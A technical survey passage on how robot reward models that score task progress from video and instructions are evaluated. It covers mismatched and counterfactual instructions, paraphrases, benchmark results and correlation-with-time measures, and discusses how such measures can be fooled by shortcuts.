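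Easy pairings can hide a fault in the reward model. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of how policies exploit visual rewards, found that Robometer's scores on drawer-opening videos collapsed when the instruction was unrelated, but not when it named the wrong drawer in the same scene.

### Tasks that overlap

The opposite problem arises when an instruction counted as wrong fits the video. ManiRewardBench includes both "group the cubes by color" and "put the cubes of the same colors together". A model that gave both instructions a high reward for the same video would be right, although the two may never appear in the same matrix because Chen and colleagues recorded them on different robots.

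Overlap can also be one-way. Another task in the benchmark is to remove a block and then stack the green cube on the red one. A video of this task fully satisfies "stack the green cube on the red cube", but a video of the stacking alone would only partly satisfy the longer instruction. *ProgressCompass* (2026), which introduces another progress model, tests a similar case by deleting steps from an instruction and keeping the video. The robot then does more than the instruction requires, and the correct final score is set at 100 out of 100. A confusion matrix would count the same high score as an error.

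Meta-World has milder cases. A robot has to reach for an object before picking it up, so a pick-and-place video deserves some credit under a reaching instruction. Button-Press-Wall and Button-Press-Topdown both end with a pressed button.

The summaries lower a model's score for correctly recognising that tasks are equivalent. Suppose two of 17 tasks are equivalent and a perfect judge gives 1 to all four pairings of their videos and instructions. Each of the two instructions then has a diagonal share of 0.5, and the judge's column-normalised mean is 0.94 instead of 1. The judge also gets no credit for either row, because a tie doesn't count as a win. Sinkhorn normalisation assumes that no tasks are equivalent, since it forces the videos and instructions towards a one-to-one match.

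The remedy is either to mark the overlapping pairs before scoring and exclude their cells, or to have people assign each cell its correct reward. Both take judgement, and the second also takes a lot of labour because a 20-task matrix has 380 off-diagonal cells.

### Training on mismatched pairs

Several reward models have already been trained on mismatched videos and instructions like those in this test. ReWiND and Robometer both train the model to predict zero progress when the video doesn't match the instruction, and Robometer's prompt also tells the model to predict 0 progress if the robot is not doing the specified task. *RynnValue* replaces the instruction in 10% of its training samples with one from another recording, and trains the model to answer that the video and instruction do not match.

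Training on mismatched videos is sensible because a reward model should reject the wrong task, but it makes a strong diagonal less surprising and comparisons with GVL or LIV uneven. The model may also learn a shortcut. If the mismatched video usually comes from another laboratory, the model can score well in training by checking whether the room suits the instruction. Liang and colleagues guard against this by taking half of Robometer's different-task pairs from a single dataset, though the two videos may still show different objects.

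Training on mismatched videos and instructions doesn't seem to be necessary. TOPReward had no such training and got the higher diagonal mass. *Dream2Reward* (2026) trains a reward model only on successful demonstrations with their correct instructions. On four real-robot tasks, the model still gave successful clips lower rewards under a wrong instruction than under the right one.

Low scores for mismatched pairs are also meaningless unless the matched pairs score high. In another of its tests, *ProgressCompass* swaps in instructions from unrelated domains, for which the correct progress is zero throughout. VLAC, a model that predicts robot actions as well as progress, had an average error of 0.0 on this test, but only because it gave low scores to everything. With the correct instruction, it finished at −63.8. TOPReward's error on the same test was 32.5 points, which shows that a model can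 rank the right instruction first and still give some reward for the wrong one.

### Every video is a success

The videos in these matrices all come from successful attempts, so the matrices can't show whether a model recognises failure. A model that returned 1 as soon as the gripper touched the object named in the instruction would produce a perfect matrix if every task had its own object. But it would also return 1 for a robot that touched the door handle without opening the door.

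*Dream2Reward*'s real-robot test set contains 200 policy attempts, 166 of which failed. The worked example could also include a failure, such as a video of a robot pulling at the door without opening it. If the model scored that video 0.75 under "open the door", close to the 0.8 for a real opening, the policy would get little extra reward for opening the door. The original three-row matrix would not show this problem.

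## Changing the instruction while the video stays the same

A harder test than a confusion matrix keeps the video the same and changes one detail of its instruction, such as the object, the place, the direction or the number of steps. The wrong pairings in a confusion matrix usually differ from the right ones in several ways, so a model can reject many of them from the objects on the table alone. Here the new instruction still fits the scene, so recognising the scene doesn't help. Researchers call this a counterfactual instruction because it describes something the robot could have done but didn't.

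Suppose a video shows a robot putting a red cup to the left of a plate, with a blue cup and a spoon also on the table.

| Instruction | What changes | Correct final score |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the red cup left of the plate" | Nothing | 1 |
| "Place the red cup to the left of the plate" | Wording only | 1 |
| "Put the blue cup left of the plate" | Object | 0 |
| "Put the red cup right of the plate" | Place | Below 1 |
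| "Put the red cup and the spoon left of the plate" | Number of steps | About 0.5 |

The score should fall when the instruction's meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. How far it should fall is often a matter of judgement. Suppose the robot puts a cup on one side of a plate. If the new instruction asks for the blue cup instead, the robot has made no progress, but if the instruction asks for the same cup on the other side of the plate, the robot has at least picked up the right cup. A tester can avoid this judgement by requiring only that the score fall, or by changing only the object, so that the correct score is zero.

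### Four changes to each instruction

*RoboValue* takes the less demanding requirement, a lower score. For each successful recording e, it measures how much the model's score rises between the first 2% and the last 2% of the video. Call this rise the gain, Δ_e(l), under instruction l. The result is the share of recordings in which the correct instruction gives the largest gain:

$$\text{TGA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\Delta_e(l)>\max_{l'}\Delta_e(l')\Big]$$

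Each wrong instruction l′ changes one of the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. The benchmark also computes the same measure with instructions from other tasks, which is close to counting the rows of a confusion matrix where the correct instruction scores highest. If a model assigned gains at random to the correct instruction and its four altered versions, the correct one would rank first 20% of the time.

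| Model | Wins against other tasks' instructions | Wins against all four altered instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flora | 81.6% | 69.5% |
| RynnValue-4B | 83.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.0% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.4% | 46.7% |
| TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.2% | 31.3% |
| Robometer | 82.0% | 29.3% |

Flora is a recent reward model that scores a robot's progress, and the Claude, Gemini and GPT models are general-purpose models with no special training in this. All seven do worse when only one detail of the instruction changes, and Robometer drops the furthest. In the part of the benchmark with unfamiliar lighting, clutter and surfaces, Robometer scores the correct instruction above other tasks' instructions in 91.1% of recordings, but above the altered versions in only 20.3%, which is what guessing would give. Someone who ran only the easier test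 would conclude that Robometer follows instructions very well.

Training data may explain the difference. Robometer's mismatched training pairs are often easy to reject, whereas Flora's training data include partly completed tasks and criteria for each step. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two models differ in many other ways. Model size is a poor explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter RynnValue does worse than the 4-billion one on the altered instructions (46.2% against 56.0%), and TOPReward does worse with the 32-billion Qwen model than with the 8-billion one.

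The measure uses gains instead of scores, so it can miss high scores for the wrong instruction. Suppose a model's score goes from 0.1 to 0.9 under the correct instruction and from 0.85 to 0.95 under the wrong one. The gains are 0.8 and 0.1, so the model passes easily, even though the wrong instruction has the higher score at both the start and the end of the video. A policy that receives the score as reward at every step would get a high total reward for doing the wrong task.

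### Ignoring the change and misreading it

A model can fail this test by giving both instructions the same gain, which suggests that it ignored the change, or by giving the wrong instruction the larger gain. *RoboValue* separates these errors by reporting how often the correct instruction wins and how often the two tie; the remaining cases are losses. The next table gives the results when only the object changes, which is the hardest of the four changes for most of the stronger models.

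| Model | Win | Tie | Loss | Wins when there is no tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 81% | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| RynnValue-4B | 79% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 11% | 28% | 69% |
| Robometer | 54% | 0% | 46% | 54% |
| RoboReward 8B | 36% | 50% | 14% | 71% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B | 9% | 72% | 19% | 31% |

Robo-Dopamine is the clearest case of a model failing to respond to the change. It scores an attempt using a demonstration of the task, and every version tested ties more than half the time on each of the four kinds of change. Yet the version in the table gives a successful attempt a higher final score than a failed one in 86% of pairs. Its scores seem to depend on whether the robot reached the result shown in the demonstration, and little on the instruction.

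Robometer never gives the correct and altered instructions the same score, so the wording does affect its scores. But when the altered instruction names a different object, Robometer scores the correct one higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. When the action changes instead, the figure is 85%.

RoboReward's ties are harder to interpret because it has only five grades, so it can detect a small difference and then round it away. When its two gains differ, the correct instruction has the larger one about 71% of the time, well above Robometer's rate. The benchmark counts a tie as a failure, which is reasonable for testing whether the reward separates the two tasks but a bit harsh for testing whether the model understood the instruction.

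### Training on altered instructions

An obvious remedy is to train on videos whose instructions differ in one detail, and Lee and colleagues did something close to this for RoboReward. Their main data source contained almost no failures, so they had a vision-language model describe each successful video and a language model propose other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, for example, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit because the robot moved the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. An automatic check removed bad examples from the training data, and people checked every example in the test set.

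Each example has a grade from 1 to 5, so this data can show whether a score falls by the right amount. A grade of 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and a grade of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal changed. The team also made partial failures by cutting successful videos short.

| Training data for the 4B model | Average error, whole benchmark | Average error, real policy attempts |
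|---|---|---|
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Altered instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Altered instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Altered instructions cut the average error on the whole benchmark by about a quarter, but made no real difference on the human-graded attempts by actual policies in the last column. Lee and colleagues conclude that the artificial failures help the model generalise, since the real attempts all come from one type of robot. The model may instead have learned to grade the kind of artificial example that fills the rest of the benchmark. These results can't separate the two explanations, because that part of the benchmark has no natural failures.

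RoboReward's results on *RoboValue* are also weak. The 4B and 8B models scored the original instruction above all four altered ones in only 9% and 13% of recordings, partly because many of their scores were tied.

### Measuring false progress

*ARS* focuses on instructions that name the wrong object, for which the correct score is easy to determine. Its benchmark has 500 simulated videos of a robot arm picking up one of two objects and placing it somewhere. Each video comes with the correct instruction and one that names the other object. According to the simulator's records, the gripper never approaches the other object, so any progress a reward model predicts under the wrong instruction is an error.

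Its first measure, the false progress suppression ratio (FPSR), is the share of the video during which the score does not rise under the wrong instruction:

$$\text{FPSR}=1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k}(t_{k+1}-t_k)\,\mathbf{1}[p_{k+1}>p_k]$$

where p_k is the score at frame t_k and T is the last frame. If a model gives 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 at frames 0, 10, 20 and 30, its score rises during 20 of the 30 frames, and its FPSR is 0.33.

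The correct–mismatch progress gap (CMPG) measures how high the false progress gets:

$$\text{CMPG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p^{+}_{i,T_i}-\max_t p^{-}_{i,t}\Big)$$

Here p⁺ is the score under the correct instruction and p⁻ the score under the wrong one. If the model in the example finishes at 0.9 under the correct instruction, its gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The gap and FPSR each catch failures that the other misses. A model that gives 0.99 throughout under the wrong instruction has a perfect FPSR of 1, because its score never rises, but its gap is at most 0.01. A model that never raises its score under any instruction also gets an FPSR of 1, so *ARS* reports how much of the video has a rising score under the correct instruction, where the robot makes progress at every step. The table shows this next to the share with a rising score under the wrong instruction, which is 1 − FPSR.

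| Model | Rising, correct instruction | Rising, wrong instruction | FPSR | CMPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 91% | 8% | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| LRM | 16% | 11% | 0.893 | 0.373 |
| TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-32B | 72% | 62% | 0.383 | 0.756 |
| TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 63% | 0.368 | 0.685 |
| SOLE-R1 | 73% | 64% | 0.361 | 0.266 |
| Robometer | 98% | 76% | 0.240 | 0.366 |
| R²VLM | 79% | 82% | 0.184 | −0.050 |

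Under the correct instruction, Robometer's scores have a correlation of 0.983 with time. Under the wrong instruction, they still rise for 76% of the video. Random noise would rise only about half the time, so Robometer is adding to its score as the robot moves the wrong object. The rises aren't trivial, because counting only increases above 0.01 improves its FPSR only to 0.306. FPSR depends on frame spacing, though, and Robometer scored eight frames per video while most of the other models scored every frame. But Robometer's training data include recordings from the same simulator, which should have helped it.

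LRM, a reward model with eleven possible scores, has an FPSR almost as high as that of ARS, but mainly because its score rarely rises. With the 8B model, TOPReward's score rises almost as often under the wrong instruction as under the correct one, but it stays much lower under the wrong one. A policy that learns from changes in TOPReward's score could therefore get quite different guidance from one that learns from the score's level.

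The gap, like diagonal mass, depends on the scale of the scores. TOPReward's figures in the table use probabilities. With log-probabilities rescaled linearly, as in TOPReward's original definition, the gaps shrink to 0.129 for the 32B model and 0.190 for the 8B model. The 8B model then has the larger gap, and both gaps are below Robometer's 0.366.

ARS, which wins by a wide margin, comes from the same team as the benchmark. It has a general-purpose vision-language model list the events in a video, check them against selected frames and then draw the progress curve. It can use later frames to reinterpret earlier ones, so unlike Robometer, it can't score an attempt that is still under way. Robometer's weakness with wrong objects also appears in *RoboValue*'s data and in CriticHack's wrong-drawer test, so ARS's advantage doesn't explain it away.

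Both benchmarks have the same weakness as counting the rows won in a confusion matrix. A model can pass even if it would give more reward for moving the red cup than the blue one when the instruction is to move the blue cup. Recording both actions in each scene would expose this error.

### Missing steps, extra steps and unrelated tasks

*ProgressCompass* uses three kinds of mismatch to vary how much of the instruction the robot carries out. In an early stop, the instruction stays the same but the video ends before the task is complete, so the correct score is the progress made by then. This changes the video, but it tests the same thing as adding a step to the instruction. TOPReward's scores were off by an average of 50.3 points out of 100, and Robometer's by 32.7. The paper's own method, which breaks the instruction into steps and has Robometer score each one, was off by 7.3.

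The second kind, extra steps, shortens the instruction instead of the video, so the correct final score is 100. The paper's method was wrong by 15.8 points and the others by 24.0 to 40.2.

The third kind of instruction is unrelated to the video. VLAC's result here was perfect only because it gave everything low scores, not because it detected the mismatch. Robo-Dopamine's error was 49.1, about what scores rising in a straight line from 0 to 100 would produce. This is less surprising because the last frame of each video served as Robo-Dopamine's goal image, which in effect defined the task as whatever the robot ended up doing.

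TOPReward's error of 32.5 may also be partly due to the set-up. The paper's settings rescale TOPReward's scores within each video. If this test used the same settings, almost every video reached the maximum score at some point, even under an unrelated instruction.

The whole test has only 15 examples, or five of each kind if they are evenly divided. That is enough to show that large errors happen, but not to rank the models.

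### Same meaning, different words

A reward model should also give the same score when someone rephrases the instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ReWiND's 17 unseen Meta-World tasks. For each task, they wrote three new phrasings of the instruction, without knowing how ReWiND would do on them, and paired all four versions with one successful video. They computed the rank correlation between the scores and time for each version, then reported the average and the variance across phrasings.

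| Model | Average correlation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| VLC | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| GVL | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| LIV-FT | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| LIV | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RoboCLIP has the lowest possible variance because its scores have no relation to time under any phrasing. Low variance is therefore useful only alongside a high average. ReWiND has the best average, but its variance of 0.04 still allows large differences between phrasings. The standard deviation is 0.2, so a task could have correlations of 0.94 for two phrasings and 0.54 for the other two.

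Extra phrasings in the training data seem to help. Without them, ReWiND's average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Part of that drop is not due to rephrasing, because the correlation on the original instructions also fell, from 0.79 to 0.66. Calculating roughly from these averages, the three new phrasings scored about 0.07 below the original with the extra training phrasings and about 0.19 below it without them. These gaps are approximate because the original-instruction figures use five videos per task instead of one.

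A high average correlation with no variance across phrasings doesn't show that a model understands the instruction. A model that ignored the text and raised its score as the video went on would get a correlation of 1 under every phrasing. Correlation also misses changes in the level of the scores. If "shut the door" halved every score that "close the door" received, the correlation would be the same for both phrasings, but the policy would receive half the reward under "shut the door".

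Paraphrases and counterfactual instructions are therefore much more informative when they are tested on the same video and their scores are compared directly. Suppose the red-cup video scores 0.90 under its original instruction, 0.85 and 0.60 under two paraphrases, and 0.20 and 0.70 under two instructions with a different meaning. The model passes a counterfactual test because the original instruction scores higher than both altered ones. But the lowest score for a correct instruction (0.60) is below the highest score for a wrong one (0.70), so if a user happened to choose the second paraphrase, the model would score the video lower under that correct instruction than under a wrong one.

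## Correlating predicted progress with time on successful demonstrations

A reward model can match every video to its instruction and still give a policy little guidance during the task. If the task is to open a door and the score stays near zero until the door is open, the policy gets almost no reward for reaching the handle. Demo alignment tests for this problem. The tester pairs each successful demonstration with its own instruction, records the model's score at every frame, and computes how closely the score correlates with elapsed time.

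### Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ

Suppose a demonstration has T frames and the model gives frame t the score s_t. Pearson's r measures how close the scores lie to a straight line when plotted against time:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here t̄ and s̄ are the averages over the video. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks: the lowest score becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on, and tied frames share the average of their ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to

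$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{T(T^2-1)}$$

where d_t is the difference between a frame's rank and its position in the video. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1.

Pearson's r is highest when the score rises at a constant rate, while ρ is highest whenever the score keeps rising, however unevenly. Four five-frame videos show the difference.

| Scores at frames 1 to 5 | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
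| 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 1.0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 1.0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

In the second row, the mean score is 0.23, the numerator is 2.04 and the denominator is 2.73, so r is 0.75. A policy would get almost no reward for the first four frames, but ρ is still 1 because every frame scores higher than the one before. In the third row, the score drops by 0.01 three times and then jumps. These drops reduce ρ to zero but hardly affect r.

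The last row may be the best description of a task with one decisive event. If the robot presses a button between frames 3 and 4, a score that jumps at that moment is arguably more accurate than the straight line in the first row, which has already reached 0.6 before the press. Both coefficients prefer the straight line. (They agree on the last row because it contains only two different scores, so ranking just relabels them.)

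### Two measures with the same name

Ma and colleagues defined value-order correlation, or VOC, in 2024 as a rank correlation:

$$\text{VOC}=\text{rank-correlation}\big(\text{argsort}(s_1,\dots,s_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big)$$

where argsort lists the frames from the lowest score to the highest. Later work mostly keeps this definition, including Chen and colleagues, *RoboValue*, and *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced VLAC. Liang and colleagues also report "VOC" for Robometer, but they compute Pearson's r. A model that produced the second row of the table would get 1 in most of these papers and 0.75 in *Robometer*.

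Chen and colleagues report both rank correlation and Pearson's r. On recordings from Open X-Embodiment, Robometer gets a rank correlation of 0.838 and an r of 0.840, while GVL running on Qwen3-VL-8B gets 0.218 and 0.443. They compute r against annotated progress rather than time where annotations exist, so the choice of coefficient may not explain the whole difference between GVL's two scores. Still, that choice seems to matter little for a model whose scores rise smoothly and a lot for one whose scores are erratic.

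Ties can also distort the VOC because the argsort formula, taken literally, never assigns shared ranks. If the sorting routine leaves tied frames in their original order, the last row of the table gets a VOC of 1 instead of 0.87, as does a model that returns 0.5 at every frame. Ties are common because GVL answers in whole percentages and RoboReward has only five grades. *RoboValue* gives constant scores a zero in one of its variants of the measure.

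The number of frames also varies. Ma and colleagues reduce every video to 30 frames, Chen and colleagues give Robometer 15 frames, and *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports separate results for sparse, medium and dense sampling. Dense sampling probably makes a high rank correlation harder to achieve, because neighbouring frames look almost identical and the model still has to order them.

### What the recording has to be like

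Time is a good proxy for progress only if the demonstrator wasted no time, progress never fell, and the recording stopped when the task was done. If any of these conditions fails, even a perfectly accurate score correlates with time at less than 1. The next table gives the result for such a score on a long video.

| Recording | Ideal score | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work to the end | Rises throughout | 1 | 1 |
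| Gripper lines up for the first half | 0, then rises | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Task finished 70% of the way through | Rises, then stays at 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Button pressed 90% of the way through | 0, then 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The correlation assumes that demonstrations are efficient, which is not true of those with hesitation or repeated attempts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some Open X-Embodiment recordings are suboptimal and add noise to their results. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains models on demonstrations that contain retries, but computes the correlation only on clean successes, excluding recordings with a recovery.

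The premise that progress never falls does not hold when a demonstrator drops a cup and picks it up again. It is also a problem for repetitive tasks. Ma and colleagues note that their measure suits tasks whose frames have one correct order, which wiping and stirring may not have. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models need data on bad behaviour, gives a subtler example in which a robot topples a bowl while moving an object towards its destination. The object gets steadily closer, but few people would call the later frames an improvement.

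Recordings very often continue after the task is complete. To correct Robometer's training labels, Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source and marked the frame at which the task was complete. They then set a cutoff for each source at the point by which 90% of those recordings had completed the task. The cutoff was 95% of the way through the video for DROID, a large collection of Franka-arm recordings, 75% for FINO-Net and 70% for NYU ROT.

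If a recording continues after the task is finished, an accurate model's r falls only slightly, as the table shows, but a model that mistakes the extra movement for progress scores higher. Suppose a task ends at frame 8 of 10 and the arm then returns to rest. A model whose predictions rise steadily to 1 at frame 8 and stay there gets an r of 0.98. A model that counts the arm's return as further progress gets 1. A model whose predictions fall to 0.75 and then 0.5 as the gripper leaves the object gets 0.74.

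### ReWiND on new tasks

Zhang and colleagues report both coefficients for the 17 unseen Meta-World tasks and for the five held-out tasks on the Koch arms. The published table labels both real-robot rows r, although its caption lists one of each coefficient, so the last column gives the two numbers in the order printed.

| Model | r, simulation | ρ, simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.91, 0.91 |
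| ReWiND without Open X-Embodiment | 0.67 | 0.64 | not reported |
| VLC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.20, 0.19 |
| LIV-FT | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.18, −0.13 |
| GVL | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57, 0.52 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| LIV | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.22, 0.23 |

ReWiND has the highest correlations throughout, and its margin over VLC in simulation is large enough to take seriously with 17 tasks. But most of that margin seems to come from ReWiND's extra training data, the Open X-Embodiment recordings. VLC trained only on the 100 Meta-World demonstrations, and ReWiND trained on the same data beats it by just 0.03 in r and 0.02 in ρ, which is well within the noise.

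ReWiND has a ρ of 1.00 on its 20 training tasks, about 0.21 higher than on unseen tasks. This gap measures the effect of novelty alone only if the two sets of tasks are equally hard, and they probably aren't. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without any Meta-World demonstrations, so all 37 tasks were new to it. Its ρ was 0.77 on the 17 test tasks but only 0.55 on the 20 training tasks. The training set includes fiddly tasks such as inserting a peg from the side and pulling with a stick, while many of the test tasks are simple pushes and presses. If the test tasks are easier, novelty lowers ρ by more than 0.21.

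The real-robot result of 0.91 is impressive given how badly VLC and LIV-FT did after training on demonstrations from the same arms. But it comes from only five tasks, which the team also used to choose between designs. RoboCLIP's near-zero results are weak evidence about its quality, because it was never meant to track progress.

### Robometer on familiar and unfamiliar recordings

All the figures in the next table are Pearson's r. The familiar set is RBM-EVAL-ID, and the new set is RBM-EVAL-OOD.

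| Model | Familiar set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| TOPReward on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GVL on GPT-5 mini | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| VLAC 8B | 0.16 | 0.17 |

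Robometer scores highest on both sets, and it beats RoboReward even when trained on RoboReward's data. Almost every model does as well or better on the new recordings, which suggests that unfamiliar rooms and robots matter less for this measure than how cleanly people recorded the demonstrations.

The baselines were handicapped to different degrees. RoboReward grades finished attempts, so Liang and colleagues had to run it on each frame separately. Its five-grade scale barely limits the correlation, because predictions that rose in five equal steps would still give an r of 0.98. Robo-Dopamine ran without the goal image it normally relies on. VLAC's figure of 0.17 is also uncertain, because its average is 0.375 in an appendix that breaks the new set down by source.

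ReWiND's low numbers are the most suspect. The familiar set includes the 17 Meta-World tasks on which Zhang and colleagues report an r of 0.83. The retrained version gets 0.63 on them, and Robometer gets 0.93. ReWiND's small network was designed for a few demonstrations from one tabletop, and training it on a million varied recordings apparently made it worse on that tabletop. The 0.46 is a fair measure of ReWiND as a general-purpose model, but not of its performance in its intended use.

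The results for TOPReward differ even more. Chen and colleagues measured an r of 0.86 on Open X-Embodiment and 0.92 on their own benchmark with the same Qwen model, against 0.42 and 0.40 here. Both teams used Pearson's r for these figures, so the confusion over VOC can't be the cause. The different videos may explain the gap, but a difference in set-up seems at least as likely, since using a chat template alone roughly halves TOPReward's rank correlation. Robometer's results fell less, to 0.84 and 0.86, when Chen and colleagues ran it.

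### Why GVL shuffles the frames

A model's score may rise with time only because the model detects that time is passing. This is the risk with vision-language models, whose scores rise in a nearly straight line for every video, good or bad, when the frames are in order. Ma and colleagues suspect that such models learn to rely on frame order from training on ordinary video for captioning and question answering.

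GVL removes the cue by showing the model the first frame, labelled as 0% progress, followed by the other frames in random order. The tester then puts the model's progress estimates back in chronological order to compute the correlation. The first frame has to stay in place because the same frames, once shuffled, could come from a door opening or a door closing.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of shuffling frames on six simulated two-armed tasks, using 1,000 attempts at each by a policy that succeeded about half the time. Successes and failures had similar spreads of correlations when the frames were in order, but the correlations for failures spread across the whole range when the frames were shuffled. With shuffled frames, treating a correlation above 0.5 as a success was right 71% of the time, or 75% when the model first saw one worked example. Shuffling therefore makes VOC more informative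 about an attempt, but not enough to make it a reliable success detector.

Shuffling the frames also makes the correlation depend on the instruction. Across 13 real-world tasks for two-armed robots, the matching instruction gave the highest correlation for nine of the videos, and the model often refused to answer when the video and instruction didn't match. With the frames in order, correlations were high whatever the instruction.

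Shuffling the frames also makes GVL's task harder. On 250 real two-armed tasks, its median correlation was only 0.12, rising to 0.37 with one worked example. Weaker models can fail for reasons unrelated to the video. Chen and colleagues argue that open models struggle to write well-formed numbers for a batch of shuffled frames, and they found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.22 with GVL and 0.87 with TOPReward on the same recordings. But TOPReward keeps the frames in order, so part of its advantage could come from the time cue that GVL removes. Its scores drop when the instructions are wrong, so time can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show how much time contributes.

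Newer general-purpose models still score lower when videos are reversed. In *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 98.42 out of 100 on one set of videos played forwards, but the best score by a general-purpose model on the same videos in reverse was 76.31.

### Grading the recordings instead of the model

Ma and colleagues also used the correlation to judge data quality, because a low correlation from a good model may mean that a supposedly expert video is poor. They graded each of the Open X-Embodiment datasets by GVL's average correlation over 20 of its recordings.

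The datasets' scores looked sensible at first. RT-1, which people recorded by steering a robot in front of a fairly fixed camera, scored 0.74. QT-Opt, in which robots collected much of the data on their own, scored 0.19, and RoboNet, which includes random arm movements, scored −0.85. DROID scored −0.01. The team watched its low-scoring videos and found that in many of them the camera missed the motion or the arm hid the object. Other researchers had already found that removing DROID from a policy's training data improved the policy.

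A low correlation can result from a problem with the video or with the model, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Ma and colleagues repeated the grading with a different model inside GVL.

| Dataset | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| BC-Z | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| D3Field | −0.70 | 0.54 |
| RoboNet | −0.85 | 0.24 |

RT-1 and Bridge score well with both models, so their scores probably reflect the recordings. When the model changes, D3Field goes from one of the worst datasets to a respectable one, and RoboNet ranks above BC-Z instead of below it.

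RoboNet's grade of −0.85 is strange, because aimless motion should give correlations near zero. A strongly negative value would mean that the model reliably put the frames in reverse order. More likely, the model often refused to answer or ignored the required format, which Ma and colleagues record as −1. If Gemini failed in this way on 17 of the 20 RoboNet videos and averaged zero on the other three, the grade would be exactly −0.85. Both models give another dataset −1, which is hard to explain in any other way.

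The same ambiguity affects tests of reward models. Zhang and colleagues show a successful demonstration in which the Koch arms pick up a sponge, pass it from one to the other and scrub a plate, and ReWiND's scores track the progress poorly. They attribute this to the model's training data, which contained no two-armed recordings from Open X-Embodiment, and to the camera angle and the sponge being hidden from view. Scrubbing is also repetitive, so even a perfect model's scores might not have risen steadily.

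If several models all do poorly on the same video, the video is probably at fault, but comparing models doesn't always show whether a low correlation comes from the recording or the model. Among the sources in the familiar set, Robometer's correlation is lowest on BC-Z, at 0.785. BC-Z recordings continue for widely varying times after the task is done, which would lower even an accurate model's correlation. For the same reason, Liang and colleagues left BC-Z out of Robometer's progress training, so the model also had less chance to learn what progress looks like there. Separating the two causes would require marking the frame at which each BC-Z task is complete and computing the correlation only up to that frame.

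## What correlation with time cannot show

A low correlation with time can come from the recording rather than the reward model. A more basic problem is that a high correlation doesn't show that the model uses the video, because a program can get a perfect score without using it.

Suppose a program only counts frames, giving frame 1 a score of 0.01, frame 2 a score of 0.02, and so on. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ between its scores and time both equal 1 on every successful demonstration. The program doesn't need the video's length, because multiplying every score by a positive constant changes neither coefficient. It also ignores what the frames show, so a correlation near 1 can't by itself show that a model recognises what the robot is doing.

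The argument shows that this test couldn't detect a reward model that works like a clock, not that any real model works that way. But many models have the information they would need to do so. In a common set-up, Robometer receives eight evenly spaced frames at once, so the fifth frame always comes a little past the halfway point. *RynnValue* describes two ways a model can exploit this kind of regularity. It can infer progress from a frame's position in the sequence, or extrapolate from its own earlier outputs. The resulting curves are smooth and barely respond to failures. RynnValue's training spaces frames unevenly, shuffles them (as GVL does at test time), and prevents each prediction from drawing on earlier ones.

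### Stalls, drops, retries and empty motions

Task progress can differ from elapsed time in several ways. The table gives accurate progress scores for four ten-frame videos, and the correlation of each video's scores with time. Scoring by elapsed time alone would give all four videos the same scores, rising from 0.1 to 1.

| What the robot does | Accurate scores | r with time |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitates, then finishes | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.93 |
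| Drops the object, retries and finishes | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.91 |
| Drops the object and carries on without it | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.24 |
| Wipes the table with an empty gripper | 0 throughout | Undefined |

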